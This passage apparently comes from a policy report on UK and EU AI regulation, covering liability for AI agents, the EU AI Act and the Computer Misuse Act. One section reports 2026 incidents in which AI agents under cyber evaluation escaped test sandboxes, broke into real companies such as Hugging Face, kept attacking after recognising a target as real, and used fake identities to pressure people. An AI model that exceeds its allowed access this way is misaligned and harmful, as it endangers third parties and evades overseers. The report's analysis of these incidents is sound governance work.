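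The Consumer Duty also requires firms to monitor what happens to their customers and, where appropriate, to test whether people understand what the firm tells them. Before launch, the broker might ask the chatbot the same questions while posing in turn as a first-time buyer, somebody behind on their payments and somebody who writes poor English, then have an adviser check the answers. After launch, it would need to review complaints and check whether some groups of customers end up with worse loans. If the chatbot fails these checks, the broker must address the problem, whereas a developer that receives a bad report from AISI does not have to.

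Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation without a court case.

Some financial firms also test their AI with outside help. The FCA's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Helps Firms To Test AI Safely* describes AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme in which firms develop and assess systems with support from the regulator and Advai, a British company that specialises in testing AI. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group, and the uses under test included financial advice and handling complaints. Banks can let Advai examine how they use AI, but a bank that has bought access to an American model cannot hand over the model itself.

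Senior managers of financial firms can be personally liable for failures. Regulators approve the people who run a firm's most important parts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Relying on a supplier may not meet this standard. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) recounts a case in which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, found that a manager had failed in this duty after accepting a supplier's confirmations, some of which were only statements of intent. An executive who bought an AI system because of the developer's own safety claims could face a similar problem.

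### Critical suppliers and the cyber consultation

A bank has limited power to make demands of a cloud company that also supplies many of its competitors. Parliament created the critical third parties regime for this reason. The Treasury first used it in July 2026, when it designated four large cloud and technology providers, and it designated five more suppliers in November, according to SCL. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly.

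A designated supplier must manage risks to the services on which the financial system depends, report serious incidents, and test whether it could keep those services running through severe disruption. It must also rehearse its response to an incident with some of its financial customers. The rules apply only to those services. If the Treasury designated a frontier developer, the regulators could ask what would happen to British banks if its model went offline, but the regime was not designed to assess whether the model helps people make weapons.

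In November 2026 the three regulators also began consulting on guidance about cyber attacks. Firms had reported more incidents to the FCA in October than in any month of the previous five years except one. A&O Shearman says that frontier models help attackers use a newly published software fix to build a working attack within hours, and that AI agents then look for the weakness in many organisations at once.

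The proposed guidance would explain existing rules for banks, insurers and other important financial firms, without adding new ones. Boards would be accountable for how their firms govern cyber risk and would need figures on matters such as unpatched software. Firms would have to decide in advance who can take a core system offline during an attack, since doing so may stop customers from reaching their money. They would also test whether they could recover if a supplier was unavailable or compromised. The regulators plan to use the guidance in supervision and enforcement, so a manager who ignored it would find it harder to show that they had taken reasonable steps. The consultation ends on 26 February 2027.

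### Medical devices

Medical device law comes closest to the system that campaigners want for frontier models, because its safety requirements apply before sale. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The manufacturer must gather clinical evidence and show that it has controlled the risks. An independent approved body checks higher-risk products, while manufacturers can declare for themselves that the lowest-risk ones comply. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

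NHS organisations that introduce health software must also follow a clinical safety standard, which involves recording the hazards and having a qualified clinician oversee the work. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on their own phone may fall outside both sets of rules, because its developer does not sell it for a medical purpose.

These rules suit a product that stays the same after approval, but an AI device may receive frequent updates and may perform worse in a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a sandbox started in 2024, lets manufacturers work through such problems with the regulator before they seek approval. The MHRA opened applications for a third phase in October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

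On 6 October the government also accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission wanted less reliance on a single assessment before sale and more checking throughout a product's life. A manufacturer might, for example, agree in advance which updates it can make without a new approval. The MHRA will explore staged authorisation, which would allow limited use of a device while the manufacturer collects evidence from real patients. It will also consider whether it needs more enforcement powers.

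Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. The MHRA promised draft guidance on updates by December 2026, and by spring 2027 it will consult on which software counts as a device and how risky each type is. Ministers will then need secondary legislation to change the definitions. A working group will try to settle how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and regulators.

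### The banks block AI agents

Banks faced the question of responsibility in November 2026, when personal agents were about to reach their customers' accounts. HSBC, Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide moved to restrict other companies' agents from accessing accounts, according to an article on the Turkish financial site Hisse.net, *HSBC dahil 5 dev bankadan kritik karar! Yapay zekaya hesap erişimi yasaklandı*. The restrictions differ between banks, and some ban transactions that the account holder has not directly approved. Lloyds' finance director, Will Chalmers, said the bank had found no evidence of agents in customers' accounts, so the measures were a precaution.

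The banks also have money at stake. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI advice could lead people to move up to £700 billion out of accounts that pay little or no interest. If 5% to 10% of deposits moved, the banks' profit on deposits could fall by a fifth or more. Customers would gain much of what the banks lost, which is a reason to scrutinise a ban that the banks justify on security grounds.

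British payment rules limit when the banks can block AI agents. If the customer agrees, a bank must normally let a service authorised by the FCA read an account or start a payment. To refuse, it needs evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. A bank has a much stronger case for blocking an agent that logs in with the customer's password. If Meta obtained authorisation for Muse, the banks would have fewer grounds to block it.

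A test in the FCA's sandbox suggests a safer way for AI agents to pay. Shortly before the Muse launch, an agent bought pizzas from Papa John's using a payment system run by Lloyds and the payments company TrueLayer. The customer had agreed limits on each payment and on monthly spending, and the agent never saw the account's security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such limits built in.

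### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Suppose a woman asks her personal AI agent to buy a washing machine for no more than £400, and it buys one for £900. An AI system has no legal personality, so she cannot sue the agent. She could try to recover her money from her bank, the shop or the company that supplied the agent.

**The bank.** If she approved the payment without noticing the price, the bank will normally treat it as authorised and need not refund her. If the agent paid without her approval, she can argue that the payment was unauthorised. If it was, the bank must usually refund it unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The law is unsettled on whether giving an agent her password would be grossly negligent. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that several large American banks have changed their terms to make customers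 responsible for whatever an agent does with the access they give it, even if it makes a mistake or is hacked. A British bank could not simply copy those terms, because a contract cannot take away consumers' rights under the payment rules.

The shop sold the machine it advertised, so it has probably done nothing wrong. But the buyer can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, which will resolve many of these disputes without any argument about AI. This right does not cover flights, hotel bookings for particular dates or fresh food, which are among the things people most want agents to buy. If she paid by credit card, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 may make the card company share the seller's liability on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, but only if the seller broke the contract or misled her. The consumer group Which? has said it is not yet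 known whether this protection applies to purchases through an AI platform.

The shop's position is different if its own chatbot made the mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind British courts, but the CMA also says in its guidance that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does.

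Her contract with the agent's supplier will normally require the supplier to use reasonable care and skill. One wrong purchase does not prove a lack of care, since even a carefully built agent makes mistakes. She would have to show that a competent supplier would have prevented this one, perhaps by making the agent check the price against her limit. The best evidence would be the supplier's test results, which the supplier holds. No court has yet applied this standard to an AI agent.

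Somebody who has no contract with the company may have a claim in negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused their loss. A patient injured by a hospital's AI system could probably show that the hospital owed them a duty. This is much harder for people who have only lost money, because English courts rarely allow such claims unless the company took on responsibility towards the claimant, as a mortgage adviser does towards a client.

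If a chatbot used by a broker in Leeds gives bad advice, customers will seek compensation from the broker, which can then try to recover the money from the chatbot's Californian developer. How much it recovers depends mainly on the developer's terms of sale, which a small firm is unlikely to have negotiated.

### Product liability and the Law Commission

Product liability could give some injured people a more direct claim against the developer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is liable for death, injury and some damage to private property, even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Act was written for physical goods, so it covers a car with faulty software but probably not a downloaded app or a model used over the internet.

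The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing these rules. It has proposed widening the definition of a product to include software and AI systems. El Balad reports that this could make companies that develop or use AI agents strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. A claimant would no longer need to show where in the developer's work the mistake occurred, but would still have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

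The Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a producer a defence if nobody could have been expected to discover the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer would struggle to use that defence if outside testers had already published a way to make similar models fail.

A wider definition would not by itself help the woman in Cardiff, because the Act does not cover purely financial losses. It would also take effect only once Parliament changed the law, and governments sometimes go years without acting on the commission's recommendations.

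## 2025 to 2026: European Union law and delayed releases in Britain

A British company that sells AI abroad must also follow the law of the countries where it sells. For many, that means the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The law firm Cooley describes the Act as applying globally to those who place AI on the EU market, so a British company can be covered without having an office in the EU. The Act also covers some companies that sell nothing there, if people in the EU use their systems' output.

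The Leeds mortgage broker is outside the Act as long as its chatbot serves only customers in Britain. If it began advising buyers in Dublin, it would have to make sure they knew they were talking to a machine. The Coventry logistics company that scores CVs with a model would come under the Act if it used the scores to hire drivers for a depot in Rotterdam. Recruitment is one of the Act's "high-risk" uses, so the company would face much heavier duties than the broker, but the EU has postponed those duties.

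### What the Act requires, and from when

An amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules and added a ban, but did not change the August 2026 start date for enforcement against general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the law as a broad pause.

| Rules | Apply from |
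|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties; rules on chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
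| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). British authors and musicians can read these summaries too, so they get part of the disclosure they have asked British ministers for, although a summary does not list each work.

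Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for such models assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in 2025 that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

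The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, but it does not approve models before release. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, including independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI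 Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

The expectation that outsiders evaluate a model comes from a voluntary code published in July 2025, not from the Act itself. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove its compliance another way.

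The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, its own staff must test it and, with two exceptions, so must qualified independent evaluators. The full text is in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that went on the market before the code or has already been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to think it more dangerous. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship normally should not, because its main selling point is that it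 can do more.

The developer can also go ahead if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer decides for itself whether either exception applies, but must justify that decision in a report to the AI Office.

Evaluators should get much of what AISI asked developers for in 2024, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would be enough for many of AISI's most demanding tests. Developers may not store or analyse what evaluators type unless the evaluators permit it.

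Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days.

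This is a form of safe harbour, and the London testing firm has no similar protection under British law. These provisions do not restrict the work to European testers, so the firm could apply. But the developer sets the selection criteria, and the firm probably could not enforce the promise in court because it is not a party to the code.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers.

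The system still relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office may let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days after launch. An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, called on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their test results. The code's drafters had already urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and cited AISI's recruitment of technical experts as an example.

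### What a developer would have to add for Britain

A developer that already follows the code has no further duty to test a frontier model before releasing it in Britain. It must still comply with UK data protection and online safety law, which the ICO and Ofcom enforce independently of the AI Office. Giving AISI access to the model remains voluntary. A developer might be able to count AISI's work towards the code's evaluation requirement, as the code does not exclude state bodies as evaluators.

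If Parliament passed a similar law, the same tests and most of the same paperwork could serve both markets. The main addition would be a duty to share the results with a British body. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, so the British government has no right to see the rest. Incident reports also go to European authorities. They are due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

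A British law that required different tests from the EU's would be more expensive to follow, and Britain has less power than the EU to insist on its own tests. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends aligning with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems, partly because companies might leave a market of Britain's size if its rules were too burdensome. Even an aligned law could be expensive for Meta, because it has not agreed to the EU code's rules on outside evaluators.

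### The study of delayed releases

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of how often companies had kept models from European users. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

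| Result | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

The percentages combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived. GovAI's summary of the study gives no minimum length for a delay, and the 7% doesn't measure how long British users usually waited. The only top-ranked model delayed was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Europeans waited 71 days for its web app, but software developers there could use the model from the same day as Americans.

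GovAI found 68 examples of delay or non-release. This total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK, since it is roughly the sum of the EU cases (11% of 375, or about 41) and the UK cases (7%, or about 26). The researchers "tentatively" attributed 56 examples mainly to regulation, particularly data protection rules on training with personal data. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models.

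Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market, though some models went only to selected organisations.

In an October 2026 article for the news site UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) used the study to argue against giving ministers new powers over foreign AI companies. Smith quotes the 7% and 11% correctly, but presents them as evidence that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access. The study does not show that access is being delayed now, because the 7% covers eight years and the most recent months had no such delays. That 7% also includes delays that had nothing to do with regulation.

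### What caused the delays

Britain had no frontier AI law during those eight years, so no such law can have caused the British delays. GovAI also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any. But the Act's duties on models applied only during the last ten months of the study period, and enforcement began after it ended. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

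Data protection is the best-supported explanation for the delays, although some of the evidence comes from companies with a reason to blame regulators. CEPA, an American think tank, says Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' data after the Irish regulator objected. Meta then withheld a new model from Europe, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. The complaint may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of why Meta withheld the model, because the company was lobbying for clearer rules at the time and had drafted an open letter that more than 50 companies signed.

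Comparing Britain with the EU is more useful, because their data protection laws are broadly the same. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Arnal makes a similar argument in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blaming how European regulators apply the law, rather than the law itself. Arnal also writes that Britain quickly determined that Meta could train on its users' data. That is slightly too strong, because the ICO said in September 2024 that it had not approved the plan and that Meta was responsible for complying with the law.

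Online safety law probably did not cause most British delays. Its main duties began only in 2025, about seven years into the period, and delays did not increase afterwards.

Some British delays may have come from European rules, because companies often launch in the EU and the UK together. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported the following month that it was still unavailable in both. If a company delays a product across the whole region because of an Irish regulator, changing British law will not speed up its release in Britain. But companies do not always treat the two markets alike. GovAI's percentages imply that at least about 15 releases were late or missing in the EU but not in Britain.

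Commercial choices are harder to separate from regulation. A company short of computing power may launch first in its largest market, and one that expects little revenue from Britain may put off the legal work. Either company could truthfully say that it was still checking the local rules. GovAI suggests that delays fell partly because the four companies became more commercial, with more experienced compliance teams and stronger reasons to sell everywhere.

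The study provides little evidence of what a compulsory testing law would do. It measures how far Europe lagged behind the United States, so it would miss the delay if a rule made a company postpone its launch everywhere. It also counts releases without measuring what users lost by waiting or what regulators prevented. According to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb say developers should build products that protect their customers' safety and privacy.

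John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should consider possible delays when designing AI rules (Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The study also notes that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle than European regulation. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, which had been on general sale. British users lost access along with everyone else, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out, and no change to British or European law would have prevented it.

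## Summer 2026: tests that reached real systems, and the law of computer misuse

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of hacking ability. In all three cases, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards a public product would have, to measure the most the models could do.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

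OpenAI was running its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. The test environment was supposed to have no route to the open internet, but the agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service they could use to obtain software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

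OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, an internal team had noticed agents using the internal service to leave each other messages, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

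The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

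### Anthropic's models and an outside tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed for months.

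- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it did not stop on that account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. In about an hour 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
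- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of transcripts and counted four incidents, all in the same partner's evaluations. The London testing firm could easily be in Irregular's position, so its contract with a developer should state who checks the internet connection before a run begins.

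### AISI's test

AISI's test compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

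AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so none of them escaped from its test environment. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

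AISI has promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. It also plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### What the Computer Misuse Act forbids

Britain's main law against hacking is UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990). Four of its offences matter most to evaluators:

| Section | What the person does | What they must know or intend | Maximum sentence |
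|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a computer do something in order to get unauthorised access to a program or data | They intend the access and know they have no authority for it | 2 years |
| 3 | Does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | They know they have no authority, and intend to impair a computer, program or data or are reckless about doing so | 10 years |
| 3ZA | Does an unauthorised act that causes serious damage, or a significant risk of it, for example to the economy or to human welfare | They know they have no authority, and intend the damage or are reckless about it | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
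| 3A | Makes, supplies or obtains a tool for use in the offences above | They intend such use or, if supplying the tool, believe it is likely | 2 years |

Authority comes from whoever is entitled to control the computer or the data. A tester can attack its own practice network, or a client's network if the client agrees. A developer's permission to test a model does not authorise the tester to enter anyone else's systems.

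It is less clear whether a tester commits an offence by probing the model itself against the developer's terms of use. Sending a prompt to a hosted model means using a program on someone else's computer. If the terms forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards, the developer could argue that it never consented to that use. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes a House of Lords ruling on a similar problem, which held that an employee who looks at data outside their job is guilty only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of their authority. If courts treated customers the same way, a vague clause in the terms would be a poor basis for a prosecution, and an explicit ban on safety testing a better one. The London firm would be wise to get written permission.

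The main offences also require a significant link with the UK. A link exists if the accused was in the UK when they acted or if the target computer was there. The Act can cover a tester in London whose target is in California, and a Californian developer whose target is in Leeds. It also covers British nationals abroad if their conduct was a crime where they did it. Nothing published so far suggests such a link in the Hugging Face case, but AISI's test would have one if its staff ran it from the UK.

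### When an agent leaves the test

Suppose the London firm tells an agent to break into a practice network. Because of a configuration error, the agent gets online and breaks into a Bristol retailer's systems instead.

The agent cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person, but a prosecutor can still look at the people who launched it and at their company. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act expressly covers a person who causes somebody or something else to do the act. Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models* therefore goes too far when it concludes that laws such as the Act will not apply because the agent is not a legal person.

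A bigger obstacle to a charge under section 1 is that the firm did not know the agent would enter the retailer's network. The firm did make a computer perform a function, and it did intend to gain access to a network, but the network it had in mind was its own. The CPS guidance states that "mere recklessness is not sufficient" for this offence, so even a firm that had skipped an obvious check would probably have a good answer to the charge.

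Recklessness about the damage is enough under section 3, but the prosecution must also prove that the accused knew the act was unauthorised. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* (2026) interprets the section the same way, and expresses doubt that it applies where the human did not know that the agent would act against an outside computer. No court has yet decided how the Act's tests of knowledge and intent apply to the operator of an autonomous agent.

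The firm's position gets much worse once somebody there knows what is happening. If an engineer sees from the logs that the agent is inside the retailer's ordering system and leaves it running to find out how far it can get, the engineer knows that the access is unauthorised. If the system then crashes, it would be enough for the prosecution to prove that the engineer saw the risk and unreasonably took it, even if they did not want the system to crash.

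A court might hold the engineer liable for starting the agent and failing to stop it after reading the logs, even if the engineer argued that the offence requires an act. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who accidentally set fire to a mattress with a cigarette, woke up, and moved to another room. Applying that rule to an agent would be new.

The time between a warning and a shutdown would be important evidence in such a case. AISI's staff took about an hour. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, but the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own network, so the alert alone would not prove that they knew of an attack on outsiders.

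A tester that has watched an agent attack strangers' systems in one run, and launches it again with the same settings, would also be in a weak position, because English courts can treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. Realising that something might go wrong does not amount to knowledge, so the Act does not cover evaluators who are careless but not wilfully blind.

### Hacking tools

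Building an attack tool for an authorised test is not an offence, because the tester does not intend anyone to commit a crime with it. Merely possessing an attack tool is not an offence either, unlike possessing a child abuse image generator, which is an offence under the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

Publishing is riskier, because a tester who posts a program that makes a model write attack code could be guilty if they believe, rather than merely suspect, that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. The CPS advises prosecutors to consider whether people widely use the tool for legitimate purposes, and whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Under this guidance, it would be hard to prosecute a developer merely for releasing a general-purpose model, since most people use such models lawfully.

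### Claims for compensation

The Bristol retailer could sue the firm for negligence without proving that anyone there knew about the break-in. According to Mondaq, such claims will probably raise fewer conceptual difficulties than a prosecution.

The retailer could use the summer's incident reports to show what a careful tester should do, such as checking every route to the internet and watching the agent as it runs. The reports also make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI called its incident unprecedented but said it expected similar ones to become more common.

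The duty of care may be the weak point, because a retailer's lost sales and investigation costs may count as purely financial losses. The retailer might also argue that the firm is responsible for its agent as an employer is for an employee's wrongdoing at work, whatever the employer knew. No court has ruled whether that principle extends to AI.

Contract law may matter more where an agent uses a public platform. In AISI's case, Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* suggests that breach of GitHub's terms may be the most immediate legal issue. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms and suspended the account involved. Proposing code to a public project is not obviously unauthorised access, because GitHub invites people to do it. The malicious code would have raised a more serious question if somebody had accepted it and it had run on other people's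 computers.

If the agent exposed customers' personal data, the retailer would normally have to tell the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, even though no human had planned the attack. The ICO could then examine the retailer's security.

### Whether a state tester is different

Section 10 of the Act protects conduct that another law authorises or requires. The intelligence agencies, for example, can interfere with computers under warrants. No Act specifically authorises AISI's tests, so AISI, like the London firm, generally depends on the consent of whoever controls the computer.

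The 1990 Act may not bind AISI, because AISI is part of a government department. By a long-standing rule, an Act binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication, and the 1990 Act does not do so expressly. It is unclear how far the rule would protect individual officials. The rule would not stop a civil claim, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for wrongs that its employees commit at work.

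If Parliament put AISI on a statutory footing, it could also authorise particular kinds of test, which would bring them within section 10. Parliament would be unlikely to authorise attacks on strangers' computers.

### The campaign for a researchers' defence

The Act has no general defence for security research done in good faith. Someone who notices a flaw in a hospital's website and gets into patient records to confirm it may commit an offence, even if they report the flaw to the hospital the same day.

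By January 2020, campaigners were warning that the Act could criminalise security professionals, according to a Computer Weekly timeline. The Home Office began a review in 2021 and set up a working group on possible defences in 2023. By November 2023 it had announced no concrete next steps, according to a briefing by the campaign group CyberUp on the UK Parliament website. In January 2025 Lord Holmes proposed an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have created a defence, but it was withdrawn, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*.

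CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, went further in December 2025, saying that a change in the law would protect researchers from prosecution "as long as they meet certain safeguards". In February 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the review was continuing (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)). The next day the Conservatives proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would only have made ministers review whether a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)).

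The King's Speech in May put reform of the Act in a separate National Security Bill, which the CyberUp Campaign called "a genuine turning point". The group was still waiting for that bill when the Lords debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the summer.

### What the planned defence would cover

People briefed on the government's plan described it to the news site The Record in May. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would apply only to scanning systems that face the internet. Researchers would have to:

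- stop as soon as they found a weakness, without confirming that it was real
- carry out the tests personally
- be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council

Officials reportedly said that about 300 people held this accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's cyber security workforce.

The plan did not address AI agents, and on these terms it would barely help the London firm. The firm's agent carries out the tests, and if it had to stop at the first weakness it found, the tests could not show whether it could exploit one.

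A researchers' defence also solves a different problem from the one that arose in the summer. It helps people who know they lack permission but have a good reason to go ahead, but an evaluator whose agent escapes by accident can usually rely on not having known that the access was unauthorised. A wider defence would be more useful to testers who probe a developer's live service in breach of its terms, though a future law on AI testing could give them a separate safe harbour.

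### Objections and replies

The Record reports that the government is worried a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. A hacker caught inside a company's network could claim to be a researcher, and investigators would have to disprove it. The Home Office said it wanted to balance support for legitimate research with national security.

Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because abandoned cases rarely attract attention. Parliament could reduce the risk by protecting only researchers who avoid unnecessary damage and report promptly, since most criminals would find that conduct difficult to fake.

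Some in law enforcement think that prosecutors' discretion is enough protection. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network told The Record that a senior police officer had said not to worry, because the CPS would take the public interest into account. Researchers answered that they could not get insurance or instruct colleagues based on such an assurance. Ollie Whitehouse of CyberUp similarly said that an update to the CPS guidance did not give employers the certainty they needed (CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’*).

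Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected to tying the defence to professional qualifications. She said this would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Requiring qualifications would exclude many hobbyists and academics, who find a significant share of the flaws that researchers report.

### The official response in August

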